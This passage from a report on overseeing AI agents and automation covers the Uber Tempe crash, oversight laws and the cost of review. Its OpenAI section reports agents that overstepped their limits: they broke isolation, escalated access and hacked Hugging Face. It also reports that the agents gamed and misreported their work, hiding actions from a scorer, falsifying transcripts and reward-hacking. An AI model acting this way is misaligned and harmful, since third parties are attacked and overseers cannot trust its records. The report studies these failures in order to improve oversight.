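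A second reply is that better logs and explanations will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but argue that better tools still depend on an alert and competent user. The redesigned display gives their argument some support, since it made people more confident without helping them catch more wrong answers. However, this was only one design, and each of the 12 participants used it for only four tasks.

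Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies. Supervisors could write down their own view before seeing the agent's, review related actions together instead of one at a time, take compulsory breaks, and regularly do the work without an agent. Employers could reward careful review instead of the volume of approved work. Most of these ideas come from research on other kinds of work, and the paper doesn't test them on people who supervise agents.

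One proposal would supply the missing feedback by having an employer plant known errors in an agent's output and tell supervisors afterwards which ones they had missed. Planting errors was impractical in Gujarat because it would have meant asking factories to pollute. It is easier with software, because a program can display a dangerous command without running it. The employer could also base bonuses on the results. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that records of this kind can turn into workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to do well on the measure without overseeing any better. For instance, a supervisor who gets used to spotting planted deletions might still miss an insurance price that came from the wrong company.

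## Records that were kept but not read in time

The people in those experiments looked at the agent's work because the researchers had asked them to. In ordinary use, however, a company may keep a detailed record that nobody opens until something has gone badly wrong. Keeping a record does not ensure that anyone reads it in time to act on it, or that the company discloses what it shows to an overseer outside the organisation.

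### The camera facing the driver

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own automated driving system, and the system was in control. An employee, whom Uber called the vehicle operator, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. Her managers were supposed to oversee her.

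The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the trip from the car's data and from a camera that Uber had pointed at the driver's seat. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes before the crash. For 34% of that time, the operator was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where her phone was. The phone was streaming a television show throughout. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road where the car would hit the pedestrian about 23 minutes later.

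The driving system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as one. The operator had just looked down again. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the collision. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

Uber relied heavily on the safety operator because it had removed other safeguards. Its software held back emergency braking in situations like this one, and Uber had switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking during automated driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking would have prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements.

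### Who could have watched the footage

Uber's managers had access to the video from the start. The company told investigators that managers spot-checked it at random, but also that the checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. Uber couldn't say how often the checks happened, because it recorded one only when the manager found something.

Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against phone use. Uber retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had watched this operator's footage before the crash.

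Waiting for a report became riskier in the autumn of 2017, when Uber went from two people in each car to one. Until then, one could report the other. Now a single person did both jobs, using a tablet to note unusual events. This operator began training for the solo role on 25 October. From then on, there was normally no colleague beside her to see the phone and report it, so managers had no such prompt to look at the video. The NTSB concluded that Uber had the means to check its operators but rarely did, and that removing the second person made this weak oversight more harmful.

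Regular checks would not have taken long. Uber had 254 operators and 16 supervisors in Tempe. If the supervisors had watched five minutes of video a week for each operator, each supervisor would have spent about 80 minutes a week. Five minutes of video from the night of the crash would have been enough to show the operator's inattention, since she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash.

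Nobody knows how often she had behaved like this before. If she did it on one trip in ten, checking one random trip a week would have had about an 88% chance of catching her at least once in the twenty weeks after she switched to solo work. Catching her might not have been enough, since half of the operators Uber caught kept their jobs and could have done it again.

Uber stopped testing the day after the crash. When it started again in December 2018, it put two people in each car and kept to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles per hour. It left the Volvo's automatic braking on and installed a camera system that detected when the person in the driver's seat had looked away for several seconds. The system sounded a chime in the car and sent a report to a supervisor, who watched the video and decided whether to act.

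The chime can make an operator look up before an accident, which no review of stored video could do. The report deals with the other weakness by giving a particular supervisor a particular clip to watch. The NTSB said these changes "begin" to address the failures in oversight. But Uber changed so much at once, including the cars' speed, that the restart can't show how much the new camera contributed.

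### Warnings at OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had people responding to alerts, but they didn't prevent its own agents from attacking Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking an internal test of hacking ability, for which OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards it uses in its products. The case is therefore only indirect evidence about agents that customers use, but the problem of who reads the records is much the same.

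The table follows OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August 2026.

| Date | What was happening | Who noticed at the time | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents that should have been isolated were leaving each other notes in a shared software store, and some had reached the internet | An internal team | The leaders of incident response still hadn't understood the significance of the notes in early July |
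| 27 June | Agents in a hacking test were scanning the internal network | On-call staff, after an automatic alert | Traced the activity to the test and the notes, and let the test continue |
| 5 July | The store had failed under the agents' traffic, and they had gained administrator control of it | Incident responders, after another alert | Took it offline and cancelled the agents' credentials |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board | Apparently nobody at OpenAI | Nothing |
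| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face, which announced an incident on 16 July | OpenAI contacted it on 17 July, as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | Agents were breaking into OpenAI's internal systems | OpenAI's security staff, after an alert | Began an investigation |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials turned up among the agents' files | The same investigation | Told Hugging Face and stopped the tests |

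OpenAI made the attack public on 21 July, eight weeks after the internal team saw the notes and more than three weeks after the first alert. The connection to Hugging Face was made nine days after the break-in began. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that the connection came when OpenAI asked for the stolen credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been.

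Slow reading was only part of the problem. On 27 June the alert worked, and the people who investigated it correctly identified what the agents were doing. They then decided that the test didn't need to stop, probably because agents in a hacking test are supposed to do things that look like an attack, which made the alert seem less alarming than it would have elsewhere.

The responders on 5 July rebuilt the store, closed the weaknesses they had found and reported a flaw to the manufacturer the next day. But the people in charge hadn't realised that the agents were cooperating, so the repair fixed the damaged software but not the agents' behaviour. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet within about a day.

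Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed or failed to act on these warnings. OpenAI acknowledges in its own report that some early signs "could have triggered an earlier response".

Another record went largely unread. OpenAI's models write out their reasoning as they work, and the company has long used automatic monitors to read it, but it had concentrated this monitoring on the coding agents its employees use rather than on training and testing. After the attack, OpenAI went back through millions of runs and found that, during one of the training runs behind the model mainly responsible, the agents had increasingly probed off-limits parts of their surroundings. Like the video in Tempe, this evidence was on file beforehand, but no monitor was regularly checking those files for it.

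### A rule for stopping when in doubt

OpenAI has since extended this monitoring to the training and testing of its most advanced models. The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop a test automatically when nobody responds to an alert.

According to OpenAI, the new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That claim covers one attack, which OpenAI had studied for weeks, so it isn't a good guide to how the monitoring would do on an unfamiliar one. A page also might not have stopped the attack, since staff had an alert two weeks before it and let the test run.

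The 30-minute rule addresses that decision more directly. It requires somebody to be sure that a test isn't dangerous enough to stop, whereas before somebody had to decide that it was. On 27 June the responders had established that the activity was real, so the rule should have led to a pause. It could still have failed if they had regarded network scanning as normal for a hacking test and counted the alert as false.

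The rule could also waste a lot of researchers' time, because attacks are rare enough that most alerts will probably be false alarms, each causing an unnecessary pause. If pauses become routine, staff may start to clear alerts as readily as users approve permission prompts.

### More messages than anyone could read

OpenAI invited two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine what the agents had done. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the main message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

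At ten seconds per message, one person would need about 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks, to read all the messages. The agents produced them in a little over five days. The researchers also had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts of individual agents' work, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

Nobody could have read all this as it happened, but the agents were supposed to have no contact with each other, so a single message between them was enough to show that the isolation had failed. Reading every conversation would have revealed much more about the agents' plans, but the first one was already good reason to stop the test. The team that saw the notes in May already had evidence of this contact.

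The transcripts were also not entirely reliable. Agents had tried to disguise their actions from the test's automatic scorer, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its scorers and monitors ultimately receive. It isn't clear whether METR and OpenAI are describing the same records. OpenAI also found little sign that the agents were trying to deceive human reviewers, but a reviewer who relied on a falsified passage could still have been misled.

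METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's response, so it can't settle who at OpenAI knew what. It also did not cover the incidents during training in May. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the researchers could examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. METR gives the formal period as 26 June to 13 July, though almost all the transcripts it reviewed were from 7 July or later. Either way, the account of the missed warnings comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

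The arrangement has something in common with Gujarat's old audits, in which the factory chose the auditor. METR took no payment, but it used roughly US$400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR also says it worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its conclusions, and OpenAI shared more than a thousand transcripts that it could have withheld. Still, an investigator who needs the company's permission for access is in a weaker position than the NTSB.

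Other outsiders may be able to fill the gap. Axios reported in August that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states had asked the company to preserve internal documents.

### Telling people outside the company

Once OpenAI knew that its agents were probably responsible, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next day. The main delay came earlier, because OpenAI did not discover the attack until a week after it had ended. A duty to report an attack within a day of discovering it would therefore have changed little.

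The earlier signs took much longer to become public. OpenAI described the message board at a security conference on 5 August, and the report published three weeks later revealed what the internal team had seen in May. In the meantime, nobody outside the company could ask why agents that were supposed to be isolated were exchanging messages. An outsider with no stake in finishing the tests might have been more inclined to stop them.

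On 26 May, agents in an unrelated piece of research used other people's exposed credentials to create files on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI says it has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack. But if someone at OpenAI had noticed it at the time and told Hugging Face, both companies would have had a reason to look for more exposed credentials, which the agents in the July attack later used to get in.

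In Tempe, Uber had hardly anyone outside the company to report to. Arizona didn't require companies to apply for permission to test automated cars, and it had almost no safety requirements for cars with a person inside. Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule within a year. That information would have helped a regulator decide whether one person per car was enough. The NTSB named the state's insufficient oversight as a contributing factor in the crash and recommended that Arizona require a plan for dealing with inattentive operators before allowing tests.

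### Whether money would have helped

A better record would have made little difference in Tempe, because the video already showed the problem clearly. A bonus for attentiveness would have worked only if someone watched that video. Uber had rewarded the operator for her performance in the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which required a manager to check whether she was watching the road. Her lack of reprimands was weak evidence that she was paying attention.

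Uber's policy was to dismiss operators who used a phone while driving, but an operator working alone had little reason to expect that anyone would check. More frequent checks would have made the penalty more credible without making it harsher. The officers in Telangana worked harder once they knew that a call centre would phone their farmers, and Uber's operators might have responded similarly to an announced weekly check.

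However, penalties have only a limited effect on attention. The NTSB cites research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation, especially when it seldom fails. This operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. The threat of dismissal might have stopped her from putting on a television show, but it would have done less to keep her attention on the road.

Uber could have given its supervisors a reason to check clips, but it would first have needed to record the checks. It recorded only violations, so a manager who had watched twenty clips and found nothing looked the same as one who had watched none. Paying for each violation found would have been unfair to managers with careful teams, and paying for each clip opened would have encouraged managers to open clips without watching. Mixing in a few clips already known to show someone on the phone would have been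 a fairer test.

For the person on call at OpenAI, stopping a test had an immediate downside that colleagues would notice, whereas much of the harm from letting it run fell on another company. In the signal model, this overseer's V may have been too low, though the staff may simply have misjudged the danger. Penalising them for missed attacks would raise V but might also make them reluctant to write down their doubts. The 30-minute rule makes stopping the expected choice without putting anyone's pay at risk.

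OpenAI now faces investigations, and Axios reported that the company had delayed the release of its next model, Astra, while it reviewed its safety practices. These consequences came too late to affect this attack, but they give OpenAI and its competitors a reason to read their records sooner. They also give companies a reason to be careful about what they tell outsiders.

The agents also had a kind of incentive. During training, a model receives a numerical reward for a good result, which makes it more likely to repeat whatever produced that result. OpenAI found that agents had sometimes earned this reward by forbidden means. For example, one was supposed to recreate a hidden program but copied it, and the scoring system treated this as a success. The reward depended on a measurement that couldn't distinguish good work from cheating, so it probably encouraged the behaviour that later escalated.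 A larger reward would have made this worse. Reading the agents' reasoning during training could have shown which results deserved no reward.

Some of the pressure to cheat came from the test. Its 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's internal evaluations, and some of those are probably impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. An agent with an impossible task can get a good score only by cheating, so removing such tasks might have prevented many of the messages that nobody read in time.

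## Laws on logs, incident reports and audits of AI

Legislators in the EU and several US states have begun to require AI companies to keep logs, report serious incidents and, in Illinois, hire an outside auditor. Under most of these rules, companies must provide information and can be fined if they don't. The rules differ much more in who checks that the information is true and who chooses and pays the checker.

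### Logs and human oversight in the EU

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include software that ranks job applicants or scores people for credit, and AI that performs safety functions in products such as lifts and medical devices. The Act calls the company that develops such a system the provider, and the organisation that uses it, such as an employer ranking applicants, the deployer.

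These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be capable of recording events automatically throughout its life. The log has to help people identify risks and monitor the system in use, but for most systems the provider decides what to record. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces on a street camera, where the log must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match and who verified the result.

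Under Article 13, the provider must give the deployer instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its foreseeable risks and, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs. Article 14 requires a design that lets a person notice unusual behaviour, override an output and stop the system. Two qualified people must normally confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act also requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of "automation bias", the Act's term for over-reliance on a system's output. This is probably the article's weakest requirement. Google DeepMind's raters followed many of an AI checker's mistakes despite on-screen warnings that it could be wrong. Article 26 more usefully requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

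Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. An authority can ask a provider for its logs, but nobody has to submit them routinely. Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system according to its instructions, but it doesn't specify how often anyone should read the logs. Uber had the video before the crash in Tempe, so it could have met a similar storage duty.

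Six months may also be too short. If an applicant begins to suspect discrimination eight months after a rejection, the employer may already have deleted the record.

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, someone must assess whether it complies with the Act. For most uses outside regulated products, the provider does this itself. Where the Act requires an outside assessor, called a notified body, the provider can usually choose one and pay its fee. National authorities approve these bodies and can withdraw approval, but Gujarat's regulator had a similar power over auditors under the old system, and it did little to make their reports accurate.

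### Serious incidents and fines in the EU

Article 73 covers incidents in which a high-risk system leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law. The provider has 15 days after becoming aware of an incident to report it to the authority in the country where it happened. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure. A deployer who discovers an incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the authority.

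The provider investigates its own system, though the authority can investigate as well. The provider must inform the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the incident's causes. This seems sensible, since a quick repair may destroy the best evidence of what went wrong.

Article 99 of the EU AI Act sets a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for providers and deployers that neglect their main duties, including those on logs and human oversight. The maximum for giving an authority incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request is lower, at €7.5 million or 1%. Article 99 does not list late incident reports among the breaches subject to the 3% maximum, so the penalty for those may depend largely on national law.

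The rules differ for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Providers of the most capable ones must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, so the provider doesn't choose the evaluator. Under Article 101, which has applied since August 2026, the Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whether it breaks the rules, supplies misleading information or refuses access to the model.

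### Incident reports in three US states

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most duties apply to large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above US$500 million.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
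| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline when life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Every year |

The Californian deadlines come from METR's *Frontier AI regulations*, and the New York deadlines from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley. All three laws also require large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This is unusual information for a regulator to have, because it can concern unreleased models.

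The reporting deadlines apply only to a narrow set of incidents. Under Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over US$1 billion in damage. New York's definitions are nearly the same.

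The attack on Hugging Face may therefore not have qualified, because nobody was hurt and the damage seems to have been far below a billion dollars. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The Illinois version excludes evaluations designed to elicit this behaviour. OpenAI's agents tried to disguise their actions from a scorer, but they were taking a hacking test, so lawyers could probably argue for or against counting it.

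According to a LessWrong post, *Congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, a federal bill would require a report within 72 hours whenever a developer loses control of a model, whether or not anyone is harmed. The post argues that a company could then no longer just repair the test environment after each escape, and might have to train models that don't try to escape. But the company might instead look for escapes less carefully.

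In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour reporting period begins when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a developer that doesn't read its logs may never learn enough for the period to begin.

### Who checks the reports in New York

New York's reports go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Developers fund the office through fees, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. They therefore pay for oversight without choosing the overseer, much as in Gujarat, where a central pool paid the auditors under the reform.

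DIGIT may have few people to check what it receives. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported the appointment in September, a little over three months before the law takes effect. The state has since opened a registration portal, and its attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

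The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks, the published plans for managing catastrophic risk. The centre is the closest American counterpart to the engineering colleges that repeated auditors' measurements in Gujarat. However, reviewing a plan does not show whether the company followed it. The centre has US$55 million in donations and capital, so its independence could depend on who the donors are.

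A large developer that fails to report an incident, misleads the public about its framework or doesn't follow it faces a civil penalty of up to US$1 million for a first violation and up to US$3 million for later ones. DIGIT can also charge US$1,000 a day for problems with a company's registration statement. A US$1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, and far less for the biggest companies.

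### Audits in Illinois and auditors in California

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 2028, a large developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks and public statements about risk. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require that they stay on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking.

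Under the Illinois law, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on what the audit finds. These limits are useful, but a developer can still hire a more lenient firm the following year, so an auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to please the developer. The law has no equivalent of the random assignment or repeat measurements in Gujarat's reform.

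The state doesn't automatically see the auditor's full report. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted version and send it to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer may remove trade secrets and material that could endanger security, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the original.

The audit also leaves out the law's section on incident reports. The safety framework has to explain how the company identifies and responds to incidents, so an auditor may well look at that procedure. But the law doesn't require the auditor to sample the company's alerts and check whether any should have been reported to the state.

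The fines are the same as in New York, and a developer can be fined for failing to have an audit or for making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. The act sets no fine for an auditor who misses or hides a problem. Employees who assess safety risks can report a violation to the state, and the company may not retaliate against them. The act sets no fine for retaliation, though other employment law may provide a remedy.

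California's *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), enacted on 9 September, requires a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may assess whether a company's AI controls comply with state law. The law doesn't require anyone to have an audit. Governor Newsom signed a companion bill on how outside organisations can verify compliance, according to CIO Dive.

Under AB 1405, registered auditors may not assess their own work or have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. "Reasonable compensation" for the audit doesn't count as such an interest, so the audited company can still choose and pay its auditor. The auditor gives the report to that company, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to send the state a copy.

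An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The final version only bars individuals from seeking or accepting one while they are working on the audit, so someone who hopes to work for an AI company could audit it and apply once the audit ends.

Auditors must keep the evidence behind their results for at least ten years, so that someone could check an audit later. The state can investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. Removal is a serious penalty because the auditor loses the right to work, but it depends on a complaint. A lenient audit pleases both the auditor and the client, so the people best placed to complain have little reason to do so. The exception is the auditor's own employees, whom the law protects from retaliation.

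Illinois already has one thing a stronger system would need, a law that requires large developers to pay the state fees covering their proportional shares of the cost of administering the act. The legislature could collect audit fees the same way and let the agency assign the auditors. The ban on payments that depend on an audit's results wouldn't necessarily prevent a bonus for accuracy, because the bonus would depend on a later check and the state would pay it.

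### Voluntary audits and embedded evaluators

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 carries no legal penalty for violations. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it.

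Unless the government appoints the auditors, each company will presumably choose and pay its own. A company that ignored the accord could still suffer bad publicity or lose favour with the administration. But this incentive is weakest for the problems an auditor is supposed to find, which are those that nobody outside the company knows about.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Yeni Şafak reported in *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026) that Sam Altman had pledged to do the same at OpenAI.

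An evaluator already working at an AI company can see problems much earlier than one who arrives after an accident. METR and Redwood Research arrived at OpenAI only after the attack was over. An evaluator already working there might have seen the agents' first notes in May.

The value of the promise depends on what evaluators can do when the company disagrees with them. If they can report their findings to a regulator without the company's permission, they provide independent information. If the company can select them, edit their reports and end their access, they have much the same problem as any auditor who depends on a client. Evaluators who work alongside the same people for years could also find it harder to embarrass them.

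### The case for fining inaccurate reports

A company that discovers a problem can report it or keep quiet. Suppose that it would lose B if the problem came out, counting fines, lost business and delays. If it hides the problem, an outsider finds out with probability q, and the company then loses B plus an extra penalty F for hiding it. Reporting is the cheaper choice if

B ≤ q(B + F), which rearranges to F ≥ B(1 − q)/q.

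For a company with US$10 million to lose, the extra penalty has to be at least US$40 million if the chance of discovery is 20%, US$10 million if it is 50%, and US$2.5 million if it is 80%. Independent checks that raise the chance of discovery can therefore greatly reduce the fine needed.

The Illinois maximum of US$1 million looks too small by this measure. With US$10 million at stake, honesty costs a company less than lying only if the chance of discovery is at least 91%. The US$3 million maximum for a later violation lowers that to 77%. Real companies also care about their reputation and the law, so getting caught in a lie may hurt them more than the fine does. Still, delaying a major model could easily cost more than US$10 million.

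The EU's maximum fines for high-risk systems have a related weakness. A provider with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined €60 million for neglecting its duties and another €20 million for misleading an authority that asks about the neglect. If only fines mattered and the authority imposed both in full, lying would be cheaper on average unless the chance of discovery was at least 75%.

Article 99 partly corrects this by requiring authorities to consider whether the company reported the breach itself. If an admission halved the €60 million fine, admitting the breach would be cheaper than hiding it whenever the chance of discovery was above 37.5%. More generally, a larger fine for hiding an incident encourages disclosure, but a larger fine for the incident itself makes silence more attractive, even though it also gives the company a stronger reason to prevent incidents.

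### Whether penalties discourage candour

A fine for inaccuracy can also make honest people say less. Three days after an incident, a company may not know what caused it or how many people it affected. If a wrong guess could cost US$1 million, its lawyers have a reason to remove every guess from the report, including those that would have helped the state respond. Engineers may avoid writing down suspicions that could later show when the company should have known about a problem.

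Safety frameworks can have the same problem. New York and Illinois can fine a large developer for not following its own framework, which gives the developer a reason to follow it but also a reason to promise little in it. A developer that promises to read every serious alert within 30 minutes takes a legal risk it could avoid by promising to review alerts "as appropriate".

The laws partly answer this objection. Illinois excuses a company's false statements about risk if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Both states ask for only a short, plain statement at first and accept amended reports later. Illinois also exempts incident reports from public-records requests, so a company can be frank with the state without telling its competitors and customers.

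Other companies can't learn from an incident if confidentiality keeps them from hearing about it. Illinois will publish only anonymised totals and other general information, starting by January 2029, and New York will do something similar from 2028. Because there are so few large developers, even anonymised reports may have to leave out a lot to avoid revealing which company is involved.

The experiments with people suggest that rewarding accuracy, without penalising people for what they report, can limit the conflict between accuracy and candour. Rajasthan's nurses could lose pay for what the record showed, so they had a reason to spoil it. Gujarat's reformed auditors earned more for accuracy and lost nothing by reporting that a plant polluted heavily.

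Copying this directly would be difficult because an AI developer might report only one or two serious incidents a year, whereas Gujarat's researchers could average many readings. An inspector could instead reassess a random sample of the company's internal alerts, including those the company had dismissed. A company that made occasional mistakes in both directions would be unlikely to face a fine, but one that nearly always dismissed alerts the inspector considered serious could.

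Sampling would help only if the alerts were still on file, and a company might respond by generating fewer of them. The inspector could check for this by planting a few harmless test incidents to see whether the company's monitoring detected them. There is little direct evidence yet on how AI developers would react, since the New York and Illinois fines don't begin until 2027. The objection about candour is strongest against fines for honest errors in an early report, and much weaker against fines for omitting something the company already knew.

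## What each extra error caught costs

An inspector who plants test incidents, or an employer who pays reviewers for accuracy, has to spend money to find out which reviewers were right. People have to read a better log even though software produces it, so the log can look cheaper than it is. A fair comparison divides the full cost of each method by the number of errors it catches beyond those that reviewers would have caught anyway.

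Suppose reviewers catch C₀ of the errors in N actions. A better log costs L to produce, adds t hours of reading per action and raises the number caught to C₁. If an hour of a reviewer's time costs w,

cost per extra error = (L + wNt)/(C₁ − C₀).

In words, this is the logging cost plus the added reading time, divided by the extra errors caught.

For a bonus of b per error caught, which raises the number to C₂, the formula is

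cost per extra error = (bC₂ + A)/(C₂ − C₀).

A is the cost of the known answers needed to tell which catches were real. The employer pays for all C₂ catches, including the C₀ that reviewers would have made without a bonus. Similarly, cash payments in Mozambique could cost as much as US$1,680 per extra girl in class because they also covered girls who would have attended anyway.

### A worked example

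In this invented example, a company's agents take 10,000 actions a week, of which 100 are errors. Its reviewers cost $40 an hour and catch 40 of the errors.

| | Better log, 30 extra seconds an action | Bonus of $50 per error caught | Better log, 2 extra minutes an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging or bonuses | $500 | $2,500 | $500 |
| Extra reading, or 500 audits of 10 minutes | $3,333 | $3,333 | $13,333 |
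| Errors caught | 55 | 50 | 55 |
| Extra errors caught | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| Cost per extra error | $256 | $583 | $922 |

The log is the better buy if it takes less than about 74 extra seconds to read. The price of the logging software hardly matters, since doubling it would add only $33 to the cost of each extra error caught.

Of the $2,500 in bonuses, $2,000 pays for the 40 errors that reviewers were already catching. Paying only for catches above 40 would lower the cost to $383 per extra error, but reviewers would then have a reason to miss errors while the company measured the baseline.

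The bonus figure also depends on how well the bonus works. Google DeepMind's bonus for fact-checkers produced no significant gain in accuracy. If the bonus here raised catches only from 40 to 42, each extra error caught would cost about $2,700.

A random sample of 500 actions would contain only about five errors, so the company would have to use most of its audits on actions that reviewers had flagged. Those audits would confirm whether the flagged actions were errors, but the company would learn little about the errors that reviewers missed.

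A bonus for catches alone also rewards reviewers for flagging everything. The company could deduct f for each false alarm. Flagging would then pay only if the reviewer thought the chance of an error was above f/(b + f), where b is the bonus. With a $50 bonus and a $5 deduction, that is about 9%.

Whether these prices are worth paying depends on how much harm an error does. If a missed error costs the company $400 on average, only the quick log of the three is worth buying.

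One week of results would not be enough to choose between the quick log and the bonus. Even if the company knew about all 100 errors, a rise from 40 to 55 caught with the quick log would be compatible with anything from one to 29 extra catches, or roughly $130 to $2,900 each. The range for the bonus would include no effect. After ten weeks, the cost per extra catch would narrow to about $200 to $360 for the quick log and $410 to $1,030 for the bonus.

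### Finding the hours to read more

Spending thirty seconds on each action takes 83 hours a week, or about two full-time reviewers. Spending two minutes would take more than eight reviewers. A company that introduces the log without hiring anyone has to take this time from other reading.

Suppose reviewers currently spend a minute on each action. If they spend a minute and a half and work the same hours, they review only 6,667 actions. At the higher catch rate of 55%, they find about 37 errors, three fewer than before the log improved.

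*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company with a similar shortage of reviewing time. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. By April 2026 the company had roughly reached the goal, and AI tools had written about 90% of the changes.

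The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load had doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. A typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many as before without comment. The share of pull requests that an AI reviewer examined rose from about 19% to 84%.

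Changes written by AI also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to completion than other changes of similar size by the same author. This is elapsed time, and reviewers may have spent much of it on other work, so an employer can't calculate the cost by multiplying it by their wages. He and colleagues found no increase in rounds of review, but *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found an 11.8% increase.

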